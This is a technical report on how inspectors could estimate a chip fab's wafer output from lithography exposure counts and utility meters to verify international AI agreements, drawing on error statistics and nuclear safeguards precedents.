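# Estimating a chip fab's output from tool and utility meters

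## What inspectors would measure and how a fab makes a wafer

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, makes chips on wafers, thin silicon discs that are 300 mm across in modern plants. One wafer carries dozens or hundreds of copies of a chip, and a large fab starts tens of thousands of wafers a month. The chips that train and run the largest AI systems come from very few plants. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. They think that only two or three plants run the process used for most AI chips.

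Researchers who want governments to agree on limits to AI development are interested in that bottleneck. An agreement might cap the number of AI chips that fabs make each year, or it might allow any number so long as every chip goes to a monitored site. Both kinds of agreement require a count of what the fabs produce. A fab's own software logs each wafer at each step, but a state that meant to break the agreement could have the fab keep a second, false set of records. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that even false declarations help, because a cheating state then has to tell much more detailed lies, which are easier to disprove. Disproving them still requires an independent figure to compare with the declaration.

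Inspectors could estimate a fab's output from tool and utility meters. They would record how often the lithography machines expose a wafer, how many hours the other tools run, and how much electricity, water, gas and chemicals the plant takes in. They would then calculate how many wafers account for those readings.

Real fabs keep most of the relevant numbers private, so the calculations here use a hypothetical fab with assumed numbers. It declares 20,000 wafer starts a month, where a wafer start is one blank wafer entering production. It has enough tools for 28,000 starts a month, prints 80 patterned layers on each wafer, and makes only large AI chips.

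### What the proposals ask of a fab

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements into categories. Six proposals include tracking chips from production onward, three include fab inspections, and two include a cap on production. None of the categories is metering a fab's output. Five proposals include power monitoring, but only to find hidden facilities.

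Inspectors would still need a separate count alongside chip tracking, because a registry follows a chip only after somebody enters it, and chips from undeclared wafers never get an entry. Koopmanschap and Barten also argue that nobody can at present build a covert fab for frontier AI chips, because such a plant is too large and complex. If they are right, secret production would have to happen inside the declared fabs, which makes the count there more important.

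Baker comes closest to proposing metering. In an appendix to the report, Baker imagines an agreement under which states declare all their cutting-edge AI chips and the machines that make them, and then considers how a state might cheat. A state could, for example, declare its machines honestly but under-report what they make. To detect this, Baker would put "in-line instrumentation" on the chip-making machines or their power systems to monitor production levels. Inspectors would also watch the fab's purchases for undeclared materials and its gates for undeclared shipments. To find undeclared machines inside a declared fab, Baker lists other measures, including inspections and checks of the floor plan for secret rooms. The summary list for cutting-edge fabs also includes instrumentation, but Baker does not specify what quantity the instruments should measure, how accurate they must be, or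 how many units of the reading correspond to one wafer. Baker offers the scheme to show what is possible, mostly with methods that have worked before, and explicitly not as a policy suggestion.

Two of the nuclear precedents apply poorly to wafers, which is a reason to take the instrumentation seriously. Baker notes that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and emit radiation, but silicon wafers emit none. Gate monitoring worked for missiles. At three sites in each other's territory, American and Soviet monitors inspected anything large enough to hold a banned item. This would work less well for wafers because they are small and light. A finished wafer weighs about 130 grams, and the usual carrier holds 25. If the hypothetical fab made 1,000 extra wafers a month, they would weigh about 130 kg and fill 40 carriers.

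In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose that inspectors visit fabs to determine the quantity and nature of the chips. They suggest using basic metrics, such as floor area or the number of lithography machines, to estimate the most a plant could make. This maximum would be a good check on output if fabs always ran at full capacity. The hypothetical fab has tools for 28,000 wafers a month and declares 20,000, so it could make 8,000 undeclared wafers a month, 40 percent of the declared figure, without exceeding the maximum. Wasil and colleagues add that inspectors could monitor fabs continuously, as they might data centres, where continuous monitoring means having inspectors present at all times. They don't specify what inspectors in a fab would watch or record.

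Scher and Thiergart (2024) also focus on capacity in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Their entry on fab inspection covers whether a plant has "the manufacturing capacity claimed", whether it builds the agreed safeguards into its chips, and whether it is producing or distributing anything without authorisation. The inspections would rely on human inspectors, cameras, interviews with employees and inventory audits, and the entry doesn't mention meters. This omission is a weakness because they consider a state willing to spend billions of dollars on defeating verification, and such a state could presumably prepare an inventory for audit. However, they count fewer than 20 facilities making cutting-edge AI chips, so even an expensive system of meters would have few sites to cover.

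The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, has the most direct need for a count of output. Article VI requires monitoring from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly, and halts AI chip production at any facility where tracking is not feasible. A later paragraph lets the treaty's governing council limit total annual production, so that no country can stockpile chips and then withdraw. Such a limit means little without a way to measure output. Scher and colleagues say in a bracketed note that an annex would have to describe the monitoring methods.

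*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists electricity monitoring and satellite imagery as ways to confirm that a fab has shut down. Confirming a shutdown is much easier than estimating output, because a closed fab and a running one draw very different amounts of power, whereas a fab making 22,000 wafers and one making 20,000 may not. For running fabs, the paper relies on surveillance and inspections, for instance to verify a maximum number of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but says it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The practical reason to use meters is that they keep running between visits.

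### The wafer's route

A wafer enters the fab as blank polished silicon and typically leaves two to four months later with transistors at the bottom and many levels of wiring above them. The fab builds these structures one mask layer at a time, where each mask layer is a pattern printed through its own mask. At the leading edge, a wafer goes through more than a thousand steps, most of them in a loop that the fab repeats for each layer.

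The loop for a level of wiring goes roughly as follows. A deposition tool lays an insulating film over the wafer. A coater spins on a light-sensitive liquid, the resist, and bakes it. The scanner, which is the lithography machine, then uses a mask to project the pattern onto the resist, one small rectangle at a time, until it has covered the wafer. A developer washes away part of the resist, leaving openings that match the pattern, and an etcher cuts trenches into the film through those openings. A cleaning tool removes the remaining resist and debris. Another deposition tool fills the trenches with metal, and a polisher grinds off the excess so that the next layer starts from a flat surface.

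The steps vary by layer. Layers that form the transistors may need implanted atoms and a burst of heat but no metal. Most layers use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), while the finest ones on advanced chips use extreme ultraviolet (EUV), which has a much shorter wavelength and comes from machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Some layers need more than one pass through the scanner. After developing, a tool measures the position and width of the printed lines. If they are off, the fab strips the resist and prints the layer again, which engineers call rework. Rework increases the scanner's exposure count without increasing the fab's output.

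| Tool | What it does to the wafer | What the plant feeds it, besides electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Coater-developer | Spins on resist, bakes it, develops it after exposure | Resist, solvent, developer |
| Scanner | Prints the pattern | Cooling water; hydrogen for EUV |
| Etcher | Cuts the pattern into the film, usually with plasma | Reactive gases, vacuum |
| Deposition tool | Adds a film of insulator, semiconductor or metal | Source gases, liquids or metals; usually vacuum |
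| Ion implanter | Drives selected atoms into the silicon | Source gases, vacuum |
| Furnace or annealer | Heats the wafer to grow a film or repair damage | Oxygen, nitrogen, hydrogen |
| Polisher | Grinds the surface flat | Abrasive slurry, ultrapure water |
| Cleaning tool | Removes resist, residue and particles | Acids, other chemicals, ultrapure water |
| Metrology and inspection tools | Measure the pattern and look for defects | Little else |

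The draft treaty's definition of chip-making equipment names lithography, deposition, etch, metrology, test and advanced-packaging tools, and Scher and colleagues note that an annex would need a fuller list. The definition omits polishers and cleaning tools, which matter for metering because they handle every wafer many times and account for much of the ultrapure water that the process tools use.

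Much of the equipment that keeps these tools running sits in the subfab, the floor below the cleanroom. It includes vacuum pumps, power supplies, chillers and the units that burn or scrub used gases before they reach the air. The large laser that drives an EUV scanner's light source is also there. Inspectors could meter individual tools from the subfab because the tools' cables and pipes run through it, and a sensor clamped to a cable would reveal less about a secret process than a camera in the cleanroom. But pumps and chillers run whether or not a wafer is in the chamber, so a good part of the consumption measured there goes to keeping tools ready.

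If a wafer takes three months to make (assumed) and the hypothetical fab starts 20,000 a month, about 60,000 unfinished wafers are in the plant at any time. One month's exposures are on wafers started over a four-month span, from three months before that month began until its end, and those wafers also leave over four months. A fab could run down its stock of unfinished wafers and ship more in a month than that month's readings would explain. Inspectors therefore need readings over many months and a count of the unfinished wafers when the readings begin.

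### Starts, finished wafers and working chips

A fab's output can be counted in wafer starts, finished wafers or working chips. Companies usually give a plant's size in wafer starts. Fewer wafers are finished than started, because some break and the fab scraps others along the way. The number of working chips also depends on how many chips fit on a wafer and what share pass their tests.

If the hypothetical fab loses 5 percent of its wafers during production, 20,000 wafer starts yield 19,000 finished wafers. At 60 large AI chips per wafer, those carry 1.14 million chips. If two thirds of the chips work, the fab produces 760,000 good chips.

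Meter readings reflect the processing done on wafers, so an estimate based on them falls between the number of wafers started and the number finished. A wafer that the fab scraps halfway through has used about half the exposures, water and etch time of a finished one. If the lost wafers fail halfway through on average, the readings would reflect 19,500 wafers' worth of processing a month. Starts are hard to estimate from these readings because a wafer that fails at the first layer adds almost nothing to them. This hardly matters for an agreement on AI chips, because a scrapped wafer contains no usable chips.

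The scanner uses the same light and electricity to expose a faulty chip as a working one, and the faults show up only in testing. If inspectors have no independent knowledge of the yield, the safe assumption is that every chip works. For the hypothetical fab, that means 1.14 million chips, 50% more than it really makes. A limit written in chips, like the one in Article VI, is therefore harder to check by meter than the same limit written in finished wafers. Most fabs also make more than one product. Scher and colleagues observe that AI chips and smartphone chips are easy to tell apart, but that applies to the chips themselves, and a plant's water meter records only the total used to make both.

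The fab also runs non-product wafers to test a tool, monitor it or condition it after maintenance. These wafers use the same machines and supplies but are never sold, so they inflate the readings. A dishonest fab would have an incentive to exaggerate their number, because inspectors would leave any wafers they accepted as test wafers out of their count.

### Estimates, upper bounds and the conversion factor

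Behind all the methods lies one division:

*output = meter reading ÷ conversion factor*

The conversion factor is how much of the metered quantity one wafer needs, such as scanner passes, etch hours or kilowatt-hours. Other fields have long used resource consumption to estimate output. Economists, for example, compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and concluded that the official figures might be exaggerated. Wasil and colleagues, who mention this example, propose converting the energy that reaches a data centre into an approximate amount of computation, but they caution that such a coarse measurement may catch only large violations.

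If a meter also records an idle load, as electricity meters do, inspectors have to subtract that load before dividing, which adds another number they must trust.

Inspectors can calculate both a best estimate and an upper bound on output by dividing the number of scanner passes by the passes each wafer needs. Suppose the hypothetical fab's scanners make 1.95 million passes in a month and each wafer needs 100, because some of its 80 layers take more than one pass. The best estimate is then 19,500 wafers, in line with what the fab declares. Suppose also that the pass counter might read up to 1 percent low, and that the inspectors cannot rule out a process that needs only 90 passes per wafer. The upper bound, which is the largest output consistent with the evidence, is then 1.95 million divided by 0.99 and again by 90, or about 21,900 wafers. It counts every pass as production unless the inspectors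 have checked for themselves that the pass was something else, such as one on a non-product wafer.

If the agreement allows 21,000 wafers a month (another assumed figure), the estimate is well below the limit and gives no sign of cheating, but the bound is above it, so the inspectors cannot certify that the fab complied. Which figure matters depends on what the agreement requires the inspectors to show. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe cooperative verification as an exchange between a Prover, who tries to demonstrate compliance credibly, and a Verifier, who examines all the available information. A Verifier who expects determined cheating will care mostly about the bound. How far the bound can exceed the estimate and still be useful depends on how much hidden production the agreement can tolerate.

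Nearly all of the gap in this example comes from the conversion factor. A perfect counter would lower the bound from about 21,900 to 21,700, while establishing that a wafer needs 100 passes would lower it to 19,700. Better meters are therefore not always the best use of money.

The conversion factor is also the easier number to falsify. If a fab needs 90 passes per wafer but tells the inspectors it needs 100, they will calculate 19,500 wafers from an accurate counter reading when the fab has done 21,700 wafers' worth of work. If the factor comes from the fab's own process documents, the inspectors are still trusting the fab's records. They could instead follow a batch of wafers from start to finish and count the passes themselves. That would help a good deal, provided the fab cannot give the watched batch extra passes.

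## How accurate the estimate would have to be

The accuracy inspectors need depends on the smallest amount of hidden output they must catch. In a large fab, that amount can be a tiny share of the fab's total output.

### A larger example fab

The calculations so far assume a fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month. A given number of wafers is easier to hide in a larger plant, so from here on the hypothetical fab declares 50,000 wafer starts a month, or 600,000 a year, and has tools for 70,000 a month. Each wafer now takes 80 exposure passes instead of the illustrative 100 used above.

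| Quantity | Assumed value | Assumed range for real fabs |
|---|---|---|
| Declared wafer starts a month | 50,000 | 20,000 to 100,000 |
| Exposure passes per wafer | 80 | 60 to 110 |
| EUV passes among them | 15 | 10 to 25 |
| Large AI chips per wafer | 60 | 60 to 90 |
| Share of chips that work | 70 percent | 50 to 90 percent |

Fabs publish little of this, so the ranges are assumptions too. Only the number of chips per wafer can be checked by geometry. A scanner prints a rectangle of at most 26 by 33 mm at a time, or 858 square millimetres, and the largest AI chips nearly fill it. If *d* is the wafer's diameter and *S* the chip's area, a common approximation is:

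*chips per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S)*

The first term divides the wafer's area by the chip's and gives 82. The second subtracts about 23 for the incomplete chips around the edge, which leaves about 60. A chip of 600 square millimetres would give about 90.

With 60 chips per wafer and 70 percent of them working, each wafer yields 42 working chips, and the fab makes 25.2 million a year. One percent of the year's output is 6,000 wafers, or about 250,000 working chips. These chip counts ignore wafers lost during production and would be 5 percent lower with the loss assumed earlier.

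Suppose a state wants 10,000 chips that nobody else knows about. It needs about 240 extra wafers, which is 0.04 percent of the fab's annual output. Even in the smallest fab in the table, with only half of its chips working, 10,000 chips would take 0.14 percent of a year's output.

### The alarm test

Inspectors compare their estimate with the fab's declaration. Every measurement has some error, so the two will differ even if the fab is honest. The inspectors therefore need a rule for how large a difference justifies an accusation.

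The alarm threshold is usually based on the estimate's standard error, σ, which is the typical size of its error. If the errors are normally distributed, the estimate for a fab that reports its output honestly will exceed the declared figure by more than 1.645σ only 5 percent of the time. Inspectors who accept a false alarm in one test out of 20 therefore raise the alarm when the estimate exceeds the declaration by more than 1.645σ.

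A fab that hides some output shifts the whole distribution upwards by the hidden amount. If it hides exactly 1.645σ, the estimate is as likely to fall below the line as above it, and the inspectors catch the fab half the time. To catch it 95 percent of the time, they need the hidden amount to be another 1.645σ larger:

*smallest excess reliably detected = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ*

For an estimate with a standard error of 1 percent, σ is 6,000 wafers a year and the smallest reliably detected excess is about 20,000 wafers, or 830,000 working chips. A fab that hides less runs a smaller risk:

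| Wafers hidden in a year | Working chips | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 percent |
| 240 | 10,000 | 5.4 percent |
| 6,000 | 252,000 | 26 percent |
| 9,870 | 415,000 | 50 percent |
| 19,740 | 829,000 | 95 percent |

At 10,000 chips, the test is hardly better than accusing fabs at random. To detect that amount reliably, inspectors would need a standard error of about 73 wafers (240 ÷ 3.29) in 600,000, or 0.012 percent.

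Accepting more false alarms helps only to a limited extent. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent lowers the detectable excess from about 20,000 wafers to about 15,000. Even at 50 percent, when inspectors would wrongly accuse an honest fab in half of their tests, the detectable excess is still almost 10,000. If inspectors tested 20 honest fabs every month at the 5 percent rate, they would make about 12 false accusations a year. A 1 percent rate would cut that to two or three, but it would raise the detectable excess to about 24,000 wafers.

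Only a smaller standard error makes a large difference, and whether inspectors can get one by waiting depends on the kind of error.

### Random and systematic error

Random error varies in both directions from one measurement to the next, so it shrinks as readings accumulate. Systematic error stays the same throughout a series of measurements, so repeating them doesn't reduce it. In a fab, the amount of rework might vary by chance from month to month, whereas a wrong figure for the passes per wafer would push every month's estimate in the same direction.

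Suppose that each monthly estimate has a random error of 2 percent and that the errors in different months are independent. Over a year the error falls by the square root of 12, to about 0.6 percent. Now add a systematic error of 1 percent. The two combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, giving about 1.15 percent for the year. After five years the random part is below 0.3 percent, but the total is still above 1 percent. The table converts these errors into the smallest rate of hidden production that the alarm test would reliably detect:

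| Length of the record | Random error only | With 1 percent systematic error as well |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 39,500 wafers a year | 44,100 wafers a year |
| One year | 11,400 wafers a year | 22,800 wafers a year |
| Five years | 5,100 wafers a year | 20,400 wafers a year |

If the only error were random, the detectable rate would keep falling as the inspector collected more readings. Because there is also systematic error, four more years of readings lower it by only about a tenth, and no amount of waiting brings it below about 19,700 wafers a year.

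A systematic error of 1 percent is also easy to make. If inspectors believe that a wafer takes 80 passes and it really takes 79.2, their estimate is 1 percent too low. To reach the 0.012 percent accuracy that would reveal 10,000 chips, they would have to know the average number of passes per wafer to within about 0.01.

The square-root rule also overstates what the inspectors can detect. It assumes that a systematic error is equally likely to be high or low, but the fab may know which it is. If the fab knows that the estimate runs 1 percent low, it can make 606,000 wafers each year and declare 600,000, and the inspectors' estimate will match the declaration.

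Inspectors can limit the effect of systematic error in two ways. They can calibrate their estimate against a known quantity, such as a batch of wafers they have followed through the plant. If they do this every quarter, and each calibration leaves an independent error of 1 percent, the errors average out to 0.5 percent over the year. They don't average out if every calibration repeats the same mistake. Inspectors can also compare this year's estimate with last year's. A constant bias affects both equally and cancels, so they only have to distinguish a jump in output from random error. But they can't use this comparison to detect a fab that has been hiding wafers from the first day.

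### The same problem in nuclear accounting

Nuclear inspectors have done this arithmetic for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert material from civilian nuclear plants into weapons. The 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for unavoidable manufacturing losses. For plutonium that amount is 8 kg.

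The hardest plants to check are those that reprocess spent reactor fuel. They dissolve the fuel and separate out the plutonium, so inspectors have to measure the plutonium in solution instead of counting objects. At intervals they close a balance:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Because of measurement error, the result is rarely zero, even when the operator is honest. The IAEA expects a standard error of 1 percent for plutonium at reprocessing plants and 0.2 percent for uranium at enrichment plants.

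In 1990 Marvin Miller of MIT calculated what a 1 percent error would mean for Japan's planned Rokkasho plant, which would handle 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, retells the argument and asks whether it still held 15 years later. With one balance a year, the same 3.29σ formula gave a smallest detectable loss of 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities. One significant quantity was about 0.1 percent of the plutonium the plant would handle in a year. The hypothetical fab's problem is worse by this measure, because its 10,000 chips are 0.04 percent of output and the smallest detectable excess is 83 times that many chips.

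Measurements don't seem to have improved enough to change this. Lyman notes that the agency's expected error was still 1 percent in 2001, and it is the same in the 2022 glossary. This is limited evidence, because the glossary also explains that these values date from the 1970s and describe what plants should achieve in normal operation, so a plant could do better without the table changing. *Safeguards and Security Analysis for Fuel Cycle Facilities* (Cipiti, 2021), a presentation from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, gives more direct evidence. It puts the uncertainty of individual measurements at 0.2 to 0.8 percent, but still estimates an uncertainty of about 100 kg a year at a plant processing 1,000 tonnes of fuel.

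One reply to Miller, a point he also made himself, was to close the balance more often. A week's plutonium at Rokkasho would be about 144 kg, and 3.29 percent of that is less than 5 kg, so a weekly balance could catch the sudden loss of one significant quantity. But Lyman notes that a full stocktaking of a large plant takes about a week. Cipiti adds in *Advanced Reprocessing Plant Monitoring Systems* that the most accurate balances require the operator to stop work and flush out the plant, which may not happen until months after a loss. The inspectors at Rokkasho settled on monthly balances and then, because even those required too many simultaneous measurements, on smaller checks about every ten days.

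Frequent balances do little to catch slow diversion. Eight kilograms taken evenly over a year is about 150 grams a week, far less than a weekly balance can detect. Cipiti found that simulated slow losses were hard to catch by accounting alone.

Even if a fab starts 240 hidden wafers on one day, their exposures naturally spread over the next three months. That adds about 210 passes a day to the normal 133,000, or 0.16 percent. A meter on a step that every wafer goes through only once would show the group arriving together, but the fab could avoid that by starting two or three extra wafers a day. Inspectors also cannot ask the fab to clear out its roughly 150,000 unfinished wafers, because that would mean three months without new starts.

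The agency's other reply was to supplement accounting with containment and surveillance, such as cameras and seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. These don't depend on σ, so they matter most when the amount to be found is small. However, they need the plant's cooperation. The team that designed the Rokkasho system credited its success mainly to full cooperation between the agency, the state and the operator, and Lyman replies that an uncooperative state is the case that matters. Cipiti warns that international inspectors can't count on a plant's guards and barriers, because the state being inspected is responsible for those protections.

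Past accounting failures have often come from systematic error. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, powder stuck to the equipment, and the unexplained shortfall grew to about 69 kg by 1994. The operator had built an instrument to measure the powder in place, but biases in its readings contributed to an uncertainty of about 15 percent, or more than 10 kg. Even if all the missing plutonium was still in the equipment, the inspectors could not rule out that somebody had taken enough for a bomb. The operator eventually spent $100 million to clean out and replace equipment, which brought the shortfall below 10 kg.

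At the Thorp plant in Britain, a leaking pipe released solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and nobody noticed for eight months. The first warning came from the safeguards department's accounting, while several of the plant's safety indicators were malfunctioning.

Wafers are easier for inspectors to account for than bulk nuclear material because they can be counted one by one. The IAEA distinguishes bulk material, such as liquids and powders, from countable items, such as fuel assemblies. Where a plant handles only items, the unexplained difference should be zero. A trustworthy count of every wafer at a point that all of them must pass would have almost no measurement error, so 240 extra wafers would stand out. Electricity and water meters lack this advantage because they measure the plant's total consumption, not individual wafers. Counting scanner passes preserves more of the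 advantage.

The glossary's list of ways to cheat also applies to fabs. A plant can take material without falsifying any measurement and hide the loss within the expected error, or it can falsify the records. It can also adjust the balance with entries that nobody verifies, such as material it claims to have discarded as waste. In a fab, the equivalent entries are test wafers, rework and scrap. If the hypothetical fab declares 1 percent of its wafers as test wafers and sells them instead, it has hidden 25 times as many wafers as it needs to make 10,000 chips.

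### How much hidden output should count

The 10,000-chip figure is an assumption too. An agreement would need its own version of the significant quantity, and the proposals discussed so far don't set one for a fab's hidden output. The closest figure is a limit on holdings from Scher and colleagues, who would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen of these Nvidia AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. One wafer from the hypothetical fab yields more than twice that many working chips, so applying the same limit to production would require detecting a single hidden wafer, which no meter could do.

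The draft treaty would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which offers another way to choose the significant quantity. If a hidden chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, roughly what an H100 does in 16-bit arithmetic, and averages half of that, 63 chips could reach the limit in a year. The fab could make them from two wafers. Ten thousand chips would reach the limit in a little over two days. Scher and colleagues deliberately set it low because nobody knows how much training is dangerous. With a limit 100 times higher, the significant quantity would be about 6,300 chips, still only 150 wafers, assuming that inspectors had a year to find them.

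The right amount also depends on the agreement's purpose. Under a production cap, an undetected excess of 3 percent may be tolerable, because it leaves the cheating state with only slightly more chips than it could lawfully have. If every chip must instead go to a monitored site, the same 3 percent is about 800,000 unsupervised chips. That is a much more serious violation, although it would also be easier to find by other means. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip with cooling, 800,000 chips would draw more than a gigawatt, and several proposals would have inspectors watch for power use on that scale. Ten thousand chips would draw 14 megawatts, which is much easier to hide. So the other checks are likely to miss the same amounts that a 1 percent meter misses.

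Nuclear inspectors have also disagreed about their figure of 8 kg, which is meant for a first bomb. Advanced weapons programmes can manage with 3.5 kg, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021). When the agency could not detect 8 kg at large plants, it adopted a looser goal based on what its measurements could achieve. The criteria it issued in 1991 left out that goal, and Lyman suggests the agency may have dropped it to hide how poor the measurements were.

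The negotiators of a chip agreement would also be tempted to set its threshold at the smallest amount the meters can detect. For the hypothetical fab, that would mean calling about 20,000 wafers a year significant because the meters are accurate to 1 percent, even though a few hundred might be enough for a forbidden training run.

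## Counting lithography exposures

Inspectors at a scanner could count pulses of light, scans across the wafer, or wafers entering and leaving the machine. They could convert each count into exposure passes, but some conversions become inaccurate when the fab changes its settings.

### How a scanner prints one wafer

A pass begins when a robot arm, the wafer handler, picks up a wafer that the coater-developer has just covered with resist. The handler centres the wafer, turns it to the right angle and lays it on a movable table, the stage.

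The scanner measures each wafer before exposing it. It finds the alignment marks left by earlier layers and calculates how far the wafer has shifted, turned or stretched, because the new pattern must line up with the old ones to within a nanometre or two. It also maps the wafer's surface height to keep the image in focus. Current ASML scanners have two stages, so they can measure one wafer while they expose another. When both jobs are done, the stages swap places.

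The lithography tool exposes the wafer one field at a time. The light falls on the wafer in a narrow strip, called the slit, which is as wide as the field but only a few millimetres high. The mask and wafer move in opposite directions, so the slit sweeps along the field's 33 mm length. The light then stops while the stage moves the wafer to the next field. Each point on the wafer needs a set dose, measured as light energy per square centimetre, or the printed lines come out too wide or too narrow.

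*EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues at ASML, 2023) defines a scanner's speed for a wafer with 96 full fields and a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²). The 96 fields, each 26 by 33 mm, have a total area of 824 square centimetres, but a 300 mm wafer has only 707, so at least 14 percent of the scanned area lies beyond the wafer's edge. In the hypothetical fab, where one large AI chip nearly fills a field, about 60 of the 96 scans print a whole chip and the other 36 print fragments. Fabs commonly print these fragments because a blank rim etches and polishes differently and can spoil the chips next to it.

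After the last field the stages swap again, and the handler sends the wafer back to the coater-developer. A pass has then produced one wafer exchange, up to 96 scans and many thousands of pulses of light:

*passes = wafer exchanges = scans ÷ scans per pass = pulses ÷ pulses per pass*

### Pulses from a DUV laser

The DUV scanners that print the finer layers use an argon fluoride laser. Engineers call them immersion scanners because they keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer. The laser fires in short pulses, 6,000 times a second in one common model, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di*.

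The number of pulses in a pass also depends on the height of the slit and the speed of the scan. The calculation here assumes 5 mm and 800 mm a second. The slit has to clear both ends of the field, so the wafer travels 38 mm during each scan:

*pulses per pass = 96 scans × 38 mm ÷ 800 mm per second × 6,000 pulses per second ≈ 27,400*

Each scan uses 285 pulses and takes just under a twentieth of a second. The light is on for about 4.6 seconds per wafer.

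The laser's maintenance schedule can be used as a rough check on this figure. Cymer (2017), a maker of lithography light sources that ASML owns, announced that it had tested a service interval of 40 billion pulses with Toshiba Memory, up from 30 billion. Cymer said that a high-volume fab used up the earlier interval in seven to eight months. At 27,400 pulses per pass, 30 billion pulses is about 1.1 million passes, or 4,500 to 5,200 a day. This is believable, since the newest immersion scanners have exceeded 6,000 wafers a day, according to ASML's *DUV lithography systems*.

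However, this check can't distinguish a scan speed of 800 mm a second from one of 600. At 600 mm a second, the result would be about 36,500 pulses per pass and 3,400 to 3,900 passes a day, which is just as believable. Inspectors would need the real scan speed for every layer before they could use a pulse count.

If all 65 DUV passes per wafer in the hypothetical fab ran on lasers like this one, its 39 million DUV passes a year would take about 1.07 trillion pulses, or 27 service intervals of 40 billion pulses. Each interval corresponds to 22,500 wafers, nearly 4 percent of the year's output. Even a supplier that never entered the cleanroom could therefore notice a large discrepancy in output by counting service visits, but a 1 percent discrepancy would be hard to detect because it is only a quarter of an interval.

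### Energy from an EUV source

An EUV scanner makes its light by hitting droplets of molten tin with a powerful laser. The tin turns into plasma and emits light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which mirrors carry to the mask and then the wafer.

The energy needed per wafer follows from the specification:

*96 fields × 8.58 cm² × 30 mJ/cm² ≈ 25 joules*

Because part of the scanned area is off the wafer, at most 21 of those joules land on it. The fab's 9 million EUV passes would take about 220 million joules in a year, or 62 kilowatt-hours, roughly what a few homes use in a day. The scanner draws far more electricity than that, because nearly all of its power goes into making the light and keeping the machine running.

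How long the light must stay on depends on how much of it reaches the wafer after reflecting off the mirrors. Hummler, who led the engineering of the NXE:3800E's light source at ASML, gives its power as 500 watts, while heise online's *EUV Lithography* puts the starting point for ASML's next upgrade at 600 watts. If the source produces 600 watts and 1 percent reaches the wafer, the wafer receives 6 watts, and delivering 25 joules takes about 4 seconds. At 220 wafers an hour, a scanner takes 16.4 seconds per wafer, so the light would be on for about a quarter of that time and the rest would go to moving, turning and swapping stages.

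If inspectors recorded light-on time, they would have to revise their conversion factor each time ASML made the source brighter. The 4 seconds would fall to about 2.5 at 1,000 watts. A droplet count has the same weakness. Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output* (2026) describes a plan to double the droplet rate to about 100,000 a second while raising the power from 600 to 1,000 watts. Each droplet would then yield 10 millijoules of EUV light instead of 12, so a wafer would need about 20 percent more droplets.

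Inspectors would also have to define what they were counting, because the number of laser shots per tin droplet differs between EUV light sources. According to heise online, the laser will strike tin 300,000 times a second, or three times per droplet at 100,000 droplets a second. *Laser pre-pulse proves key to EUV ramp* (Hatcher, 2012) describes an earlier source that needed two hits per droplet.

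Measuring the energy at the wafer avoids these problems, because at a given dose 25 joules exposes the same area whatever the source's power. But inspectors then need to know the dose. A fab that moved to a more sensitive resist and cut its dose from 30 to 27 mJ/cm² could print 11 percent more wafers with the same light energy. If the inspectors kept using 30, the hypothetical fab could make about 667,000 wafers a year while the energy reading matched its declared 600,000.

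### How fast scanners work

Inspectors need scanner speeds to work out the maximum number of passes a fab could make, and to estimate passes from a scanner's running hours by multiplying the hours by the speed.

| Scanner | Type | Wafers an hour | Dose for that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:2050i | DUV immersion | 295 | not given |
| NXT:2150i | DUV immersion | about 310 | not given |
| NXE:3600D | EUV | 160 | 30 mJ/cm² |
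| NXE:3800E | EUV | 220 | 30 mJ/cm² |
| EXE:5200B | EUV with larger optics (High NA) | 175 | 50 mJ/cm² |

The first speed comes from ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i*. According to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2150i*, that machine is 5 percent faster than its predecessor, which Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* lists at 295 wafers per hour. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its 2025 annual report, gives 220 for the NXE:3800E, though the chief executive says 230 in the same document.

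These speeds hold only at the stated dose. Based on the light-on time estimated above, doubling the dose on an NXE:3800E to 60 mJ/cm² would add about 4 seconds per wafer and cut its speed to around 175 wafers an hour.

Installed machines also get faster. Tom's Hardware reports that the NXE:3800E ran at 195 wafers an hour when ASML first shipped it in 2024, and that ASML has since upgraded machines inside customers' fabs to 220. Inspectors who didn't know about the upgrade and multiplied running hours by 195 would underestimate the passes by 11 percent. ASML claims on its DUV page an average productivity gain of 5 percent over 12 months, so an old figure for those scanners would soon be out of date too.

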